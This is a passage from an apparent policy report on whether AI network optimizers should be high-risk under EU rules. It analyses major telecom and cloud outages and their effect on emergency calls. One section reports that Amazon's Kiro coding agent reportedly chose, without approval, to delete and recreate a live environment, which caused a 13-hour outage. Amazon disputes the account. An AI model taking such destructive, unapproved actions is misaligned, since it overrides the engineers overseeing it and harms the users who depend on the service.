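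Regulating the operator can work even if the operator cannot see inside the model, because it can demand behaviour it can check, for example that the software never switches off any cell on a protected list. NIS2 supports this approach, because Article 21 requires operators to consider the vulnerabilities of each direct supplier and the quality of its products.

Contracts help small operators less, because small operators have little bargaining power. Contracts are also usually private, so if one operator discovers a flaw, the others may not hear about it. An operator's contract normally binds only its direct supplier, which may have licensed the model from another company.

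Shared faults are even harder to deal with by contract. An operator can ask a supplier to update its customers at different times, but it negotiates only for itself and cannot easily check what happens at other operators. Article 22 of NIS2 allows EU authorities to jointly assess the risks of a critical supply chain, which could include an optimizer that many networks use, but it does not require them to examine every such product.

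Regulators could solve part of the problem by writing minimum terms that every operator must put in its contracts with AI suppliers. Small operators would have the protection that large ones can negotiate. The terms could also require suppliers to stagger updates and warn all their customers about a flaw. This would amount to regulating AI suppliers through their customers, and regulators would still have to decide which optimizers are dangerous enough to need the terms.

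## Whether losing a service injures people

Regulators would have to decide whether losing a service is a danger before they could decide which optimizers are dangerous. European telecom operators see an outage as a loss of availability, while people who want to class optimizers by the consequences of failure see it as a threat to life and health. Three mobile outages between 2024 and 2026 are relevant evidence because each one blocked emergency calls and led to a detailed investigation.

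All three outages began when people carried out planned work on a network, and no AI optimizer caused any of them. They are evidence of what a bad change can do to callers, but not of how often an AI system would make one.

### How an emergency call reaches an operator

A mobile phone calling Triple Zero in Australia needs a radio link to a nearby cell, which passes the call to the network's core, the central equipment that tracks connected phones and routes their calls. The phone company then carries the call to a national answering service, which Telstra runs under a government contract, according to iTnews' *Telstra emergency call ops did not spot Optus triple zero outage*. An operator there asks whether the caller needs police, fire or ambulance and transfers the call. In the United States, the phone company sends a 911 call to a local call centre instead.

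A break anywhere on this route stops the call. An optimizer in a mobile network can affect the first two links, because it can switch off the cell or change settings in the core.

A phone that cannot use its own network is supposed to try any other network it can find. Australian engineers call this "camp-on". It works only if a rival network covers the same place and the phone stops trying to use its own network.

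A partly working phone network can be worse for callers than one that has failed completely. If a phone company's towers stop transmitting, the phone finds no signal and searches for another company's network. If the towers keep transmitting after the equipment behind them has failed, the phone may stay connected to a network that cannot carry the call. In Optus's outage of November 2023, for instance, some phones tried to call through 3G towers that no longer provided any service. An Australian rule is meant to prevent this by requiring base stations to release phones when they are cut off from the rest of the network.

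### The safeguard that disconnected AT&T's customers

The clearest example comes from AT&T in the United States. The FCC's *February 22, 2024 AT&T Mobility Network Outage Report and Findings* (2024) describes how an employee added new equipment to the network at 2:42 a.m. to increase its capacity. The equipment's settings were wrong, and nobody had reviewed them, although AT&T's procedures required a colleague to do so.

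Other equipment passed the error further into the network. Three minutes after the change, an automatic safeguard called "protect mode" disconnected the core from the towers to stop the problem from spreading. This cut off all voice calls and 5G data on AT&T's network across the country, affecting more than 125 million devices.

Many of AT&T's towers were still transmitting during the outage, and the company broadcast six public warnings over its 4G network. Phones attached to an AT&T tower could receive these warnings but could not call 911, and more than 25,000 emergency calls failed. Phones that attached to another company's tower could complete 911 calls.

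Protect mode protected the network, as AT&T had designed it to. Supporters of the European Commission's draft rely on separate safeguards, which can prevent damage to equipment, but at AT&T the safeguard itself cut off emergency calling for everyone.

Engineers removed the faulty equipment within about two hours. Every phone then tried to reconnect at once, the kind of signalling storm that ETSI has described, and the registration systems could not keep up. Some 911 calls were still failing that afternoon.

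The outage also disconnected FirstNet, the network that AT&T runs for police, firefighters and ambulance crews, until 5:00 a.m. Emergency responders therefore lost service at the same time as the public. AT&T began telling FirstNet users about the problem 53 minutes after restoring their service. The FCC counted the calls that failed but gave no figures for injuries or deaths, and it is impossible to tell from blocked calls alone whether anyone was harmed.

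### Why emergency calls failed at Optus when ordinary calls did not

Optus's outage on 18 September 2025 was much smaller than AT&T's and much harder to notice. Optus's board asked Kerry Schott, a transport and infrastructure executive, to investigate, and published her review that December. TelSoc, an Australian telecommunications society, published a detailed account of it.

Optus and its contractor Nokia had upgraded 15 of 18 firewalls successfully, according to *Quick takes on the Triple Zero Outage at Optus* (2025), from the engineering blog Surfing Complexity. Before the sixteenth upgrade, an Optus engineer was unsure of the procedure and decided to isolate the equipment first as a precaution. This meant locking a gateway that carried voice calls, which is safe only if someone diverts the calls beforehand. The instructions to Nokia did not clearly include this step. Nokia then chose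 a procedure from 2022 that omitted the diversion, and three reviewers did not notice.

Nokia locked the gateway shortly after midnight. Ordinary calls failed briefly, until the phones registered on secondary gateways. Each emergency call, however, needed a new registration attempt. With the usual gateway locked, the phone had to select another gateway, another company's network or another radio technology, and it often failed to find one that worked.

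Callers made 605 attempts to reach Triple Zero over almost 14 hours, and 150 of them connected, 84 by another path through Optus's network and 66 through a rival network. The other 455, about three quarters, appear not to have connected.

In the review, Schott could not fully explain why so few calls switched to a rival network, but highlighted one setting. Optus had earlier cut the time a phone spends on an emergency call attempt from 600 seconds to 10 because certain Google phones had trouble reconnecting to Triple Zero after a failed call. Other Australian networks use between 150 and 600 seconds. According to TelSoc, the short setting appears to have made a successful switch less likely, and Optus has since gone back to 600 seconds.

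In laboratory tests with the 10-second setting, iPhones that received a prompt rejection usually tried a second route and often got through. Those that received no answer started searching for a 3G network, although Australia's 3G networks had closed. Some reached a rival network after 40 to 60 seconds and others never did. iTnews' *Optus review uncovers 40-60 second delay with emergency calling camp-on* quotes Schott as writing that people in an emergency are unlikely to wait that long in silence. Some callers may have hung up before their phones finished searching.

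The timer is the kind of setting an optimizer might adjust. People changed it to make emergency calls more reliable, but the change may have made calls less reliable during a type of failure nobody had considered. Software that learned the best value from past calls could make the same mistake, because its data would contain few or no such failures.

Schott blamed the outage on carelessness and on staff who did not follow procedures. Surfing Complexity objects that the engineer who locked the gateway carried out the approved procedure correctly. The blog is wrong that none of the mistakes involved ignoring a process, since some engineers had skipped the meetings meant to assess the work. But it is right about the central step, where the procedure lacked the diversion. A script that followed the procedure perfectly would have blocked the same calls.

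### What ordinary performance measures missed

iTnews' *Optus firewall upgrade behind 13-hour Triple Zero outage* reported that two days after the outage, Optus's chief executive, Stephen Rue, said the company's monitoring had shown nothing abnormal after the change. He also said Optus did not specifically monitor whether emergency calls were getting through. Schott's review later gave a slightly different explanation, that Optus did track emergency calls but only as a national total, so successful calls in the unaffected states hid the failures in South Australia, Western Australia and the Northern Territory.

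Alerts also went off within minutes, but Nokia's staff assumed the planned work had caused them. Checks after the change showed that call failures were rising, but the people doing the checks did not notice.

AT&T's figures help explain why a general measure is so insensitive to this problem. Its outage blocked more than 92 million voice calls, about one in 3,700 of them to 911. If every emergency call on a network with that mix failed while everything else worked, the share of calls that connected would fall by less than 0.03 percentage points, which an engineer would probably take for normal variation. The energy saver's target would move even less, because an emergency call adds almost nothing to the data a network delivers.

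The national answering service could not detect the problem either, because blocked calls never reach it. Telstra told the Senate inquiry that its systems had worked normally that day and that it had found no evidence of failed calls. It learned of the outage from Optus's televised press conference.

Between 10:13 a.m. and 2:11 p.m., five customers told Optus that they could not reach Triple Zero, a failure its monitoring systems had not detected. One of the five asked for advice on buying a new phone. The call centre's script did not prompt staff to pass the reports on. Optus tested emergency calls only after South Australia's ambulance service contacted it at 1:31 p.m.

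At 2:20 p.m. Optus told Nokia to unlock the gateway, and emergency calls worked again within minutes. Almost all of the 14 hours had passed before anyone realized anything needed repair. Even then Optus misjudged the damage. James Chisholm, a senior communications official, recalled in his *Senate Estimates Opening Statement* that Optus first told the government up to 10 calls had failed.

A closed-loop optimizer could have done better or worse than the engineers, depending on what it measured. If it had counted emergency calls separately in each state, it could have reversed the change before most people in Adelaide woke up. It would have had little reason to do so if it had used Optus's national figures.

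### How firmly the deaths are linked to the outage

Early reports linked four deaths to Optus's outage. The New Daily (2025) listed a 68-year-old woman in Adelaide, two people in Perth aged 74 and 49, and an eight-week-old boy near Adelaide. South Australian police soon said the outage was unlikely to have contributed to the baby's death, because his grandmother had immediately called again from a phone on another network.

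The reported number of deaths linked to the failure has changed. Chisholm told senators there were three. Information Age reported that by the time Schott's review came out in December, police had told Optus that only two deaths were linked to the failure. The Point also gave two in September 2026 and added that coroners were still investigating. Some news reports still give the number as four.

In these accounts, "linked" means little more than that a person died after someone could not get through to Triple Zero. To conclude that the outage caused a death, a coroner would also have to find that the failed call delayed help and that the person would probably have survived if help had come sooner. The baby's case does not meet the first condition, because the second call followed at once. The published accounts do not show whether the other two deaths meet either condition.

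The outage may therefore have contributed to two deaths, but the evidence is too uncertain to say that it caused them. This uncertainty matters most for reporting serious incidents under the AI Act, because an investigator would need to reach some conclusion about the cause.

This matters less for classification if an increased hazard counts as endangerment, as it does in the draft's product chapter. In that case, the best evidence from Optus is the 455 failed calls. Those callers had lost the usual way of getting help, even if many turned out not to need any.

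### How a wrong date spread through Telstra's network

Telstra's outage on 8 July 2026 affected 8.8 million people, according to Information Age's report of evidence to the Senate. The outage began with a server in Melbourne that supplied the time to other equipment in the mobile network. Staff replaced the server's chassis to fix a power fault and switched the server back on at 2:50 a.m. Technology Audit Partners' *Findings Report on the July 8th Telstra Outage* (2026), which Telstra commissioned, found that a GPS card in the server had restarted without a software update it needed and set the date to November 2006.

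The error came from the way GPS satellites number weeks. They count from 0 to 1,023 and then start again, so the receiver has to determine the current cycle. A receiver that uses the previous cycle gives a date 1,024 weeks, or almost 20 years, too early.

Equipment normally compares several time sources and follows the majority, so one wrong clock should do little damage. But since 2020, Telstra's time servers had been able to take the time from one another. In October 2025, staff had also connected the Melbourne server to its GPS card to get around an unreliable link to Sydney. This gave the server a higher rank than its designers had intended, so other servers copied the wrong date, which made it appear confirmed. When most of the available sources gave the year as 2006, much of the phone equipment accepted the date.

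At about 4 a.m., the equipment that manages phones' connections began to restart, and the remaining capacity could not handle the load. At its peak, the problem affected about 45% of calls and data sessions. The wrong date also corrupted records for about 30,000 groups of network addresses. Phones using those addresses could not connect even where the network had capacity.

Telstra had put the work in its highest risk category, but the auditors found that nobody had checked the installed software beforehand or checked afterwards that the server was giving the right date. At Optus, Nokia had rated the change as having "no impact", so it did not get a deeper engineering review. The opposite labels made little difference because neither team tested the one thing that the change could break. Moving an optimizer into a higher risk tier would likewise make little difference unless the duties included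 testing the services that depend on it.

Engineers did not isolate the server until 7:11 a.m. Alarms from the time servers did not appear in Telstra's standard monitoring tools, and a few people checked them only during business hours. The two engineers who knew the equipment best had worked on it that night and were on a compulsory break.

### How many blocked callers needed help

Telstra also made successful test calls to Triple Zero early in its outage. Its chief executive reports in *Triple Zero Senate Inquiry, opening statement from Vicki Brady* that 59,321 emergency calls connected over the whole outage and 611 produced an error, which is about 1%. At that rate, ten test calls would all succeed about 90% of the time. A few successful tests can rule out a failure like the one at Optus, which blocked most calls from the affected area, but they cannot rule out one like Telstra's.

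The outage also allows a comparison between two kinds of failure. During the morning, many phones could not connect to Telstra at all, and many of those switched to rival networks. Optus and TPG carried about 3,200 more emergency calls from Telstra customers than usual. The 611 errors came from a second fault, which Telstra identified that afternoon, when most services were working again. In these cases the network responded with an error message, and according to an early count in Information Age, only 172 of 604 such calls then went through on another network. The comparison is rough, since nobody knows how many callers gave up during the morning, but it is consistent with phones being less likely to switch networks when their own is partly working.

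Telstra's system automatically started a welfare check whenever it detected a failed emergency call. Telstra's *Our mobile network outage has been resolved* gives the results:

| Result of the check | Callers | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Caller did not need assistance | 338 | 55% |
| Emergency services were already there or had been contacted | 102 | 17% |
| No response, so Telstra referred the case to police | 148 | 24% |
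| Telstra referred the caller to an emergency service | 23 | 4% |

Police followed up the callers who had not responded and reported no adverse outcomes. Telstra says it knows of no life-threatening outcome from the outage. A death in South Australia that week raised the question of whether it was connected to the outage, but Telstra said there had been no active outage in the area, according to SBS News' *Telstra says no 'active outage' in area where person died* (2026).

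These figures include corrections that Telstra (2026) made on 2 September, the day it released the auditors' findings. The company raised the number of errors from 604 to 611 and moved the start of the outage from 3:38 to 2:50 a.m. Michael West Media's *Lack of oversight, expertise drove major Telstra outage* mentions eight additional failed calls, one more than the increase in Telstra's total. In July, The Daily Aus' *Telstra faces Senate inquiry after major outage last week* reported 639 welfare checks and seven callers who needed assistance, compared with 23 referrals in the final count.

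The results partly support both sides. More than half of the callers needed nothing, so a failed emergency call usually injures nobody. But about one in five either already had emergency services involved or needed Telstra to contact them. For the 23 callers in the last row, the failed call had not yet led to any help.

If the same 4% applied to the 455 failed calls at Optus, about 17 of those callers would still have needed someone to send help. For most of the day Optus did not know that it should check on them. By the same rough estimate, if an energy-saving optimizer cut off 600 villages, as in the earlier example, about two of the 50 or so blocked callers would still need help when someone checked on them. The number would perhaps be higher, because they would have no rival network to switch to.

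### Availability and safety

The telecom associations correctly describe all three outages as losses of availability, but they are wrong to infer that safety was not involved. A person who needs an ambulance cannot phone for one when the service is unavailable. The FCC also connects availability to safety when it bases its interest in reliable networks on its legal duty to protect the "safety of life and property". The AI Act uses similar words in its definition of a safety component, although an American statute does not bind a European court interpreting them.

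Defenders of the narrow reading can correctly reply that an outage does not cause the heart attack or the fire, and that the evidence of injury is thin. Two deaths have been linked to three large outages, but the connection is unproven, and Telstra's outage caused no known serious harm. This evidence is not enough to show that network failures regularly kill people.

There is much stronger evidence for a narrower claim, that blocking emergency calls endangers people. AIOTI's statement that a disrupted network does not affect human safety and health is hard to defend when a company has had to refer 23 callers to emergency services after their calls failed. But the narrower claim doesn't cover most of what people lose in an outage. Most of Telstra's 8.8 million affected customers missed messages, payments or a morning's work, which the European Commission's draft would treat as inconvenience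 or financial loss.

The number of affected customers is a poor guide to danger. Telstra's outage disrupted ordinary service for millions, but about 99% of the emergency calls it recorded got through. Most people noticed nothing during the Optus outage, yet three quarters of the emergency calls in the affected area failed. The danger depended on which part of the network had stopped working, whether phones could switch to a rival network, and how soon somebody checked on the callers.

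## Whether automated changes cause outages, and whether AI alters the answer

People started all three of those outages during planned work, so supporters of optimizers argue that having software make the routine changes would give tired engineers fewer chances to make mistakes at night. Critics reply that software can spread one mistake to every site before anyone notices.

Five large outages between 2019 and 2025 help test both claims, because automatic processes contributed to each. No published account lists a decision by an AI system among the causes. The cases people have blamed on AI are newer, smaller and more disputed.

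### A risk rating that fell after each success

On 8 July 2022 Rogers, one of Canada's largest phone and internet companies, was in the sixth of seven phases of an upgrade to the core of its network. At 4:43 a.m., staff tidying up the settings of some routers (the machines that direct data through a network) deleted a filter. The filter had limited how much routing information (lists of the paths data can take) those routers sent to the core. Without it, they sent more than the core routers' memory could hold, and the core failed within 15 minutes.

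More than 12 million customers lost service, according to Xona Partners' *Assessment of Rogers Networks for Resiliency and Reliability* (2024), an independent review for Canada's telecom regulator. Rogers's mobile and home networks shared one core, so both failed, along with payment services that relied on them. Many customers could not call 911. As at AT&T in 2024, the towers kept transmitting after the core failed, so many phones did not switch to a rival network. Rogers did not warn the companies that run Canada's 911 networks until almost four hours after its staff deleted the filter.

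Rogers had rated the first change in the series as high risk and later ones as medium. It rated this one as low because its risk-assessment algorithm took the success of the earlier changes into account. The low rating meant that staff did not have to test the change in a laboratory or get approval from more senior people. Xona Partners concluded that the rating went against industry practice, which requires a high rating and a laboratory test for a change like this one.

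Nothing in the review suggests that the algorithm used machine learning. It was advisory and made no changes to the network itself, but its advice determined how carefully people checked the work.

The earlier successes were poor evidence about the sixth phase. The core failed within minutes of the filter's removal, so the earlier phases cannot have tested running without it. Even if all the phases had been alike, five successes would not have justified much confidence, because a change with a one-in-five chance of failing will still succeed five times in a row about a third of the time.

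A run of successes also doesn't show how bad a failure would be. Yet Rogers's algorithm used past success to lower the risk rating of a change that could take down the company's whole network.

Operators could make the same mistake by letting an optimizer act alone because its recommendations have been good so far. A year of good results at night in a city where cells overlap is weak evidence of how the software will perform at night in a valley with one transmitter.

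Rogers has since adopted a new algorithm that would have rated the change as high risk. Xona Partners approved of the algorithm but considered it too complex to judge how well it works until it has been used.

### Routers that disconnected themselves

Optus's outage of 8 November 2023 also began with a flood of routing information. It cut off about 10 million retail customers and 400,000 businesses, according to Gregory's *An Analysis of the Optus National Outage and Recommendations for Enhanced Regulation* (2023).

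Optus first blamed the outage on a routine software upgrade, after which an international network had sent it bad data. Press reports identified that network as an exchange run by Singtel, Optus's parent company. Singtel disputed this and pointed to automatic safeguards in Optus's routers. According to iTnews' *Optus outage blamed on edge router default settings*, Optus then confirmed to the Australian Senate that about 90 routers had disconnected themselves to avoid an overload. The limits that triggered the disconnection were default settings.

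The upgrade started the flood and the safeguard turned it into an outage, so both explanations can be true. Kelly Bayer Rosmarin, then the company's chief executive, conceded that the network "should have coped", according to the Parliament of Australia's *Optus' response to the network outage*. Engineers had largely restored service by 4 p.m., about 12 hours after the failure, and only then focused on finding the root cause. Optus later reconfigured its network to stop such large routing changes from spreading.

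Rogers's core routers crashed because they had no limit on the routing information they accepted, and Xona Partners was right to criticise that. But Optus's routers had a limit and disconnected when they reached it, which suggests that engineers must also decide how a router responds at its limit. Disconnecting protects the router but cuts off its customers, whereas a router that discards the excess can keep using the paths it already has.

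Disconnecting may have been sensible for any one router, but it was disastrous when about 90 did it at once. An operator takes a similar risk by giving every copy of an optimizer the same emergency rule, whether a person wrote the rule or a model learned it.

### Two programs and one address record

The October 2025 outage at Amazon Web Services (AWS), the largest cloud company, is the closest of the five to a failure of an autonomous optimizer. It involved DynamoDB, a database service that many other AWS services depend on. Other software finds DynamoDB through a record in the domain name system (DNS), the internet's address book.

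AWS keeps that record up to date with a closed loop. A program called the Planner monitors the machines that share DynamoDB's traffic and regularly produces a new plan for dividing it among them. Three programs called Enactors put the plans into effect, running independently so that the others can continue if one fails. No person approves each plan. According to AWS's *Summary of the Amazon DynamoDB Service Disruption*, the purposes of these updates include adding capacity, handling broken hardware and distributing traffic efficiently. AWS does not describe any part of the system as AI.

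The failure on the night of 19 October took four steps:

1. One Enactor checked that its plan was newer than the plan in force. It then ran into unusual delays while applying it.
2. The Planner meanwhile produced many newer plans, and a second Enactor quickly applied one of them.
3. The first Enactor finally reached DynamoDB's record for Northern Virginia and replaced the newer plan with its old one. It did not repeat its check, which was by then out of date.
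4. The second Enactor ran a routine clean-up that deleted very old plans, including the one that had just come into force. This left DynamoDB's record with no addresses in it.

Programmers call this a race condition, because the result depends on which program acts first. The deletion also prevented every Enactor from applying a new plan, so engineers had to repair the record by hand. AWS had installed several Enactors to make the system more reliable, but this race could not have happened with only one.

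Engineers restored the record in under three hours, but other automatic processes prolonged the outage. The software that manages AWS's servers tried to renew contact with all of them at once, and the attempts timed out faster than it could complete them. Later, automatic health checks tested new machines before their network settings had arrived, marked working equipment as faulty and removed it from service. Engineers stopped these removals by switching off the automatic response to failed checks.

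The outage lasted about 15 hours and disrupted hundreds of companies, including Apple and McDonald's, according to Bloomberg's *Amazon Cloud Reputation Takes Hit After Outage Lasting 15 Hours* (2025). People calling businesses that used AWS's call-centre service heard busy tones or silence. AWS reported no injuries. It switched off the Planner and the Enactors worldwide until it could fix the race condition and add protection against incorrect plans.

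In an earlier AWS outage, in December 2021, an automated program started cascading failures that affected Netflix, Disney's amusement parks and robot vacuum cleaners, according to *Amazon says software problem was at root of huge Internet outage* (Soper and Gillum, 2021).

### A file for a machine-learning model

Cloudflare runs a worldwide network that carries and protects traffic for other companies' websites. One of its products uses a machine-learning model to estimate whether each request comes from a person or a bot. The model needs a file listing the traits it uses to make this estimate. Software rebuilds the file every five minutes and sends it to every machine in the network, because bot operators change tactics quickly.

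On 18 November 2025, Cloudflare changed the access permissions in a database. A query that builds a file of traits then began to return duplicate entries. The file normally listed about 60 traits, but the new version exceeded the limit of 200 that engineers had set to control memory use. The software that routes customers' traffic crashed when it read the file, and visitors to many websites saw an error page (Cloudflare, 2025).

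Engineers were introducing the database change gradually, which is normally good practice. But the query ran every five minutes, sometimes on an updated part of the database and sometimes on an old one, so each run could send a good file or a bad one to the whole network. A gradual rollout gives little protection if the next automatic step takes effect worldwide.

It also made the fault harder to diagnose, because the network kept recovering and failing again. Engineers at first suspected an attack. Cloudflare's status page, which runs on another company's equipment, happened to fail at the same time, which made an attack seem more likely.

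AI was involved only because the file was for a machine-learning model. People changed the permissions, ordinary software built the file, and the model made no decision that caused the crash. But new files went out so often and so widely because the model had to be kept current, and an AI optimizer that retrains on fresh data could require the same kind of updates.

Some customers were still on an older version of Cloudflare's software, which did not crash but gave every request a score of zero, as if it came from a bot. Customers who blocked bots would have turned away large numbers of real visitors without any error to alert the engineers. An AI controller could easily fail this way, by producing output that looks normal but is wrong.

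### Maintenance software that reached too far

Google uses software to prepare its data centres for maintenance by moving computing jobs to other machines or stopping them until the work is over. On 2 June 2019, maintenance began at one location, and the software listed the jobs to stop there.

The list included the programs that control Google's network. According to Google Cloud (2019), two incorrect settings, both normally harmless, had made these programs eligible to be stopped. A bug then allowed the maintenance software to stop them in several other locations at the same time.

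Google had designed its network to run for a while without controllers, and it did so for several minutes. Then the affected locations lost some of their connections, and the remaining ones became congested. Customers could not reach their servers in four regions of North and South America, and YouTube and Google's office software also had problems. Google's account does not mention AI.

The maintenance software was meant to work on one location at a time, but the bug and the settings gave it access to much more. A regulator who relied on the intended scope would have underestimated the software's reach. To measure an optimizer's reach, an assessor would have to find out what it can technically change, as well as what its supplier intends it to change.

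### Why repairs took so long

Failed automation can also make the damage harder for people to repair. In the operators' timelines, restoring service took longer than finding the fault.

| Outage | Time to find the cause | Time to restore service | What slowed the repair |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rogers 2022 | About 14 hours | About 26 hours | Engineers' remote access ran over the failed network |
| AWS 2025 | 50 minutes | About 14½ hours | Dependent systems became overloaded as they restarted |
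| Cloudflare 2025 | About 2 hours | 3 hours for most traffic, under 6 for everything | The fault came and went, and looked like an attack |
| Google 2019 | 1¼ hours | Almost 4½ hours | Repair tools competed for the congested network, and settings data was lost |

Rogers had the worst of these problems. Its staff used the company's own phone and internet service, so when the network failed they could not easily talk to each other. Managers had to send out SIM cards from rival companies. Engineers had also made several changes that night and did not know which one to undo.

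At AWS, Cloudflare and Google, engineers had to switch off an automatic process as part of the repair. This supports the AI Act's requirement that people be able to stop a high-risk system. But a stop button doesn't help much if it works only over the network that has failed, and it can't undo what the software has already done. Google needed another three hours to recover after halting the maintenance software, partly because it had to rebuild the controllers' settings.

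Good automation can also speed up a recovery. When Rogers brought its network back, it let phones reconnect gradually to prevent a signalling storm, a technique it had learned from an outage in April 2021. Xona Partners also recommended automatic rollback, which returns equipment to its earlier settings when a change goes wrong, but was unsure whether it would have helped in this case.

### The AI agents at Amazon

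An AI agent can carry out a series of actions on a computer by itself. In February 2026, the Financial Times reported that Amazon's coding agent, Kiro, had caused an outage at AWS the previous December. Engineers had allowed it to make certain changes, and it chose to "delete and recreate the environment", according to a Reuters summary in The Standard. The outage lasted 13 hours.

The Decoder reported that the newspaper had four sources. Employees also described a second incident involving another of the company's AI tools, and one said engineers had let the agent work on a problem without intervening. TechRadar's *Recent AWS issues blamed on AI tools* adds that the AI tool's output did not go through the approval that a human worker's output would normally need.

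Amazon replied that the cause was "user error", not AI. Someone had configured access permissions incorrectly, which Amazon said could happen with any developer tool or with manual work. The interruption affected only one service, a tool that customers use to track their cloud spending, in one of 39 regions. Amazon received no customer inquiries about it and called the report of a second outage "entirely false".

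The two accounts of the December outage differ on what to call the cause, but their facts are compatible. Amazon does not deny that Kiro made the change, and the newspaper's account does not rule out that a person had given Kiro too much access.

Amazon's explanation helps with prevention, because tighter permissions would have stopped Kiro, a script or a careless engineer. It is less convincing as a reason for discounting AI's role. A script with the same permissions would have deleted the environment only if somebody had written that step, but the engineers who gave Kiro its task apparently did not expect it to choose deletion. Excessive permissions are therefore more dangerous when a system has more actions to choose from.

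Amazon also introduced mandatory peer review for access to live systems. This is a step back from closed-loop autonomous operation, because another person now has to check certain work before it goes ahead. Amazon had blamed the permissions, so adding peer review suggests that it no longer wanted to rely on permissions alone.

A second dispute followed in March 2026 over Amazon's shopping site. Roytburg (2026), in *Amazon puts humans further back in the loop*, described four serious incidents in one week, including a six-hour failure that prevented customers from checking out. An internal document had listed AI-assisted changes as a factor in a pattern of incidents, but someone removed that reference before the meeting where staff were to discuss it. The original note mentioned a "high blast radius", according to Ars Technica's *After outages, Amazon to make senior engineers sign off on AI-assisted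 changes* (2026). "Blast radius" is the engineering term for what this report calls reach.

Amazon said that only one of the incidents involved an AI tool and that none involved AI-written code. In that case, an engineer followed wrong advice that the tool had inferred from an outdated internal wiki. According to Fortune (2026), the company has also said publicly that the cause was unrelated to AI and that its systems had let an engineering team's mistake spread further than it should have.

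If Amazon's account is right, the AI system was advisory, and the person between it and the live website did not catch the error. The European Commission's draft often treats a person's involvement as a reason to exclude a system from the high-risk class, and this incident is a small piece of evidence against doing so.

Engineers used Kiro and the advice tool for particular tasks and did not leave them to tune a running system, so neither is an autonomous optimizer. Neither dispute involved emergency calls. The December case is still relevant because an AI system reportedly made a destructive change to live infrastructure without anyone approving it.

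### The outages of November 2026

A cluster of failures in November 2026 led many people to suspect that AI was the cause. Microsoft's email and workplace tools failed on 11 November, and a communications fault at the US Federal Aviation Administration grounded aircraft for hours. JPMorgan Chase, Apple and the National Security Agency also had problems.

Grantham-Philips, Chan and Huamani (2026), in *Tech outages are piling up, and AI is raising the stakes*, reported for the Associated Press that the US government saw "zero" indication that the outages were linked or that there had been an attack. Many of the failures seemed to come from routine updates, security patches or other malfunctions. Microsoft said AI did not cause its outage.

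AI may contribute to outages indirectly. AI tools are finding many new security flaws, and organisations are hurrying to patch them before hackers can use them. A patch is a change to a running system, and a hurried one can cause a fault. The US director of national intelligence attributed the NSA's outage to patching of this kind.

In this chain of events, AI increases the number of urgent changes that people have to make, and perhaps reduces the time they have to test them, but it does not change any settings itself. Moving optimizers into a higher risk tier would therefore have no effect on this problem. Rules on how operators manage changes might help, although an operator that tests a patch for two weeks leaves the flaw open for that long.

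### Counting outages by cause

Planned work by people preceded at least six of the eight large outages discussed so far, counting AT&T in 2024, Optus in 2025 and Telstra in 2026. Only AWS's outage clearly began without any human change. This is weak evidence in favour of automation, because these cases are famous for being large or unusual and are not a fair sample. Companies also rarely publish reports about changes that went well, and calculating a failure rate requires counts of both successful and failed changes.

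Statistics on the share of outages that people cause also depend heavily on who classifies the outages, because the label "human error" can be applied in different ways. Amazon applied a version of it to an outage in which an AI agent had deleted the environment. One could equally apply it to the AWS race condition, because people wrote the programs, or withhold it from the Rogers outage, where an algorithm had indicated to staff that no further checks were necessary.

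Even a reliable figure would not settle whether automation helps. Suppose a phone company's engineers make 1,000 changes a month and one in 1,000 causes an outage, so the company has about one outage a month. It then installs an optimizer that makes 100,000 changes a month, of which one in 20,000 causes an outage. Each change is now 20 times less likely to cause an outage, but the company has about five outages a month.

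Whether customers are worse off depends on the size of those outages. If each of the five affects a single cell with good overlap from neighbouring cells, hardly anyone will notice, and the engineers' one monthly mistake may have been much worse. A useful comparison would need the number of changes, the share that failed and the number of people each failure affected, with separate figures for people, scripts and AI systems.

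Xona Partners expects automation to make networks more resilient by removing manual mistakes, but gives no figures for the effect. It also advised Rogers to keep auditing its new automation tools so that they do not cause outages through errors or poor data. This position is reasonable on the available evidence, because automation can prevent the kind of mistake that started several of these outages but can also spread one much further than a person could.

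### What carries over to AI controllers

A faulty change spreads just as far when an AI system makes it. Cloudflare's bad file would have crashed the same machines if an AI system had written it, and Google's network controllers would have stopped no matter who or what had sent the command. The kind of race condition that AWS had can also occur with AI, since any controller takes time to measure, decide and act. An energy-saving system may correctly conclude at one o'clock that a neighbouring cell has room for more traffic, then switch off the booster ten minutes later, when the neighbour is full. A better model does not solve this unless the software checks again just before it acts.

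Several of the remedies also work equally well on commands from a person, a script or an AI system, because they check the command and not the reasoning behind it. AWS could refuse to publish an empty address record, and Cloudflare could keep the old file whenever the new one is too large. Google Cloud promised to make its software reject orders to stop controllers in several places at once, "regardless of origin".

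Such rules protect only against dangers that somebody has thought of. Scripts have this problem too, since no one at AWS had foreseen the race condition, but AI makes it worse. Engineers can read a script and list the commands it might send, even if they miss some of the ways those commands can combine. They may not be able to make such a list for an agent that can choose to delete the system it is working on. An optimizer that can only switch cells on and off is much easier to contain, even if it uses a complex model to decide when.

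Faults are harder to find and fix in a trained model than in conventional software. AWS could reconstruct the order in which its programs had acted, and Cloudflare could publish the code that crashed. A trained model may contain no equivalent line of code, so an investigator would need at least a record of the data it received, the version in use and the commands it sent.

Repairs to an AI model are also less certain than repairs to conventional software. A programmer can remove a race condition and retest the exact sequence of events that triggered it. Retraining a model may correct one mistake but change its behaviour elsewhere, so the operator has to repeat tests that the old version had already passed.

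AI could nevertheless do better than a script in a situation the script's designers did not foresee. AWS's automation could not repair the empty record because nobody had programmed it to handle that state. A more flexible system might have recognised the problem and restored the last working plan within seconds. It might also have taken a destructive step, as Kiro reportedly did when it deleted an environment. An operator could test which is more likely by breaking a copy of the network in unfamiliar ways and recording how the AI system responds.

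## Whether separate controllers fail together

Testing an AI system on a deliberately broken copy of a network shows the operator how that system fails, but not how many others would fail at the same time. The AI Act also treats each system separately. This is reasonable if failures are independent, because a power grid or phone network can usually keep working while engineers repair one faulty controller. But if several controllers fail at once, they can do serious damage together even if each is fairly harmless alone.

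Hacker, Edwards and Kasirzadeh (2026), in *AI, Digital Platforms, and the New Systemic Risk*, list the synchronised failure of several AI models as a separate danger. They criticise the Act for tying systemic risk to the most advanced general-purpose models, which it identifies mainly by how much computing was used to train them. Regulators may therefore overlook smaller AI systems deep inside critical infrastructure. An energy saver takes very little computing to train, however many cells it controls.

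### A thousand controllers and one shared cause

Functional-safety engineers design protective equipment such as emergency shutdown systems, and often install two or three copies in case one fails. When several copies fail for the same reason, they call it a common-cause failure. They usually measure it with the beta factor, the share of each copy's failure probability that comes from causes that strike all the copies at once. Beta ranges from zero, where the copies fail independently, to one, where they only fail together.

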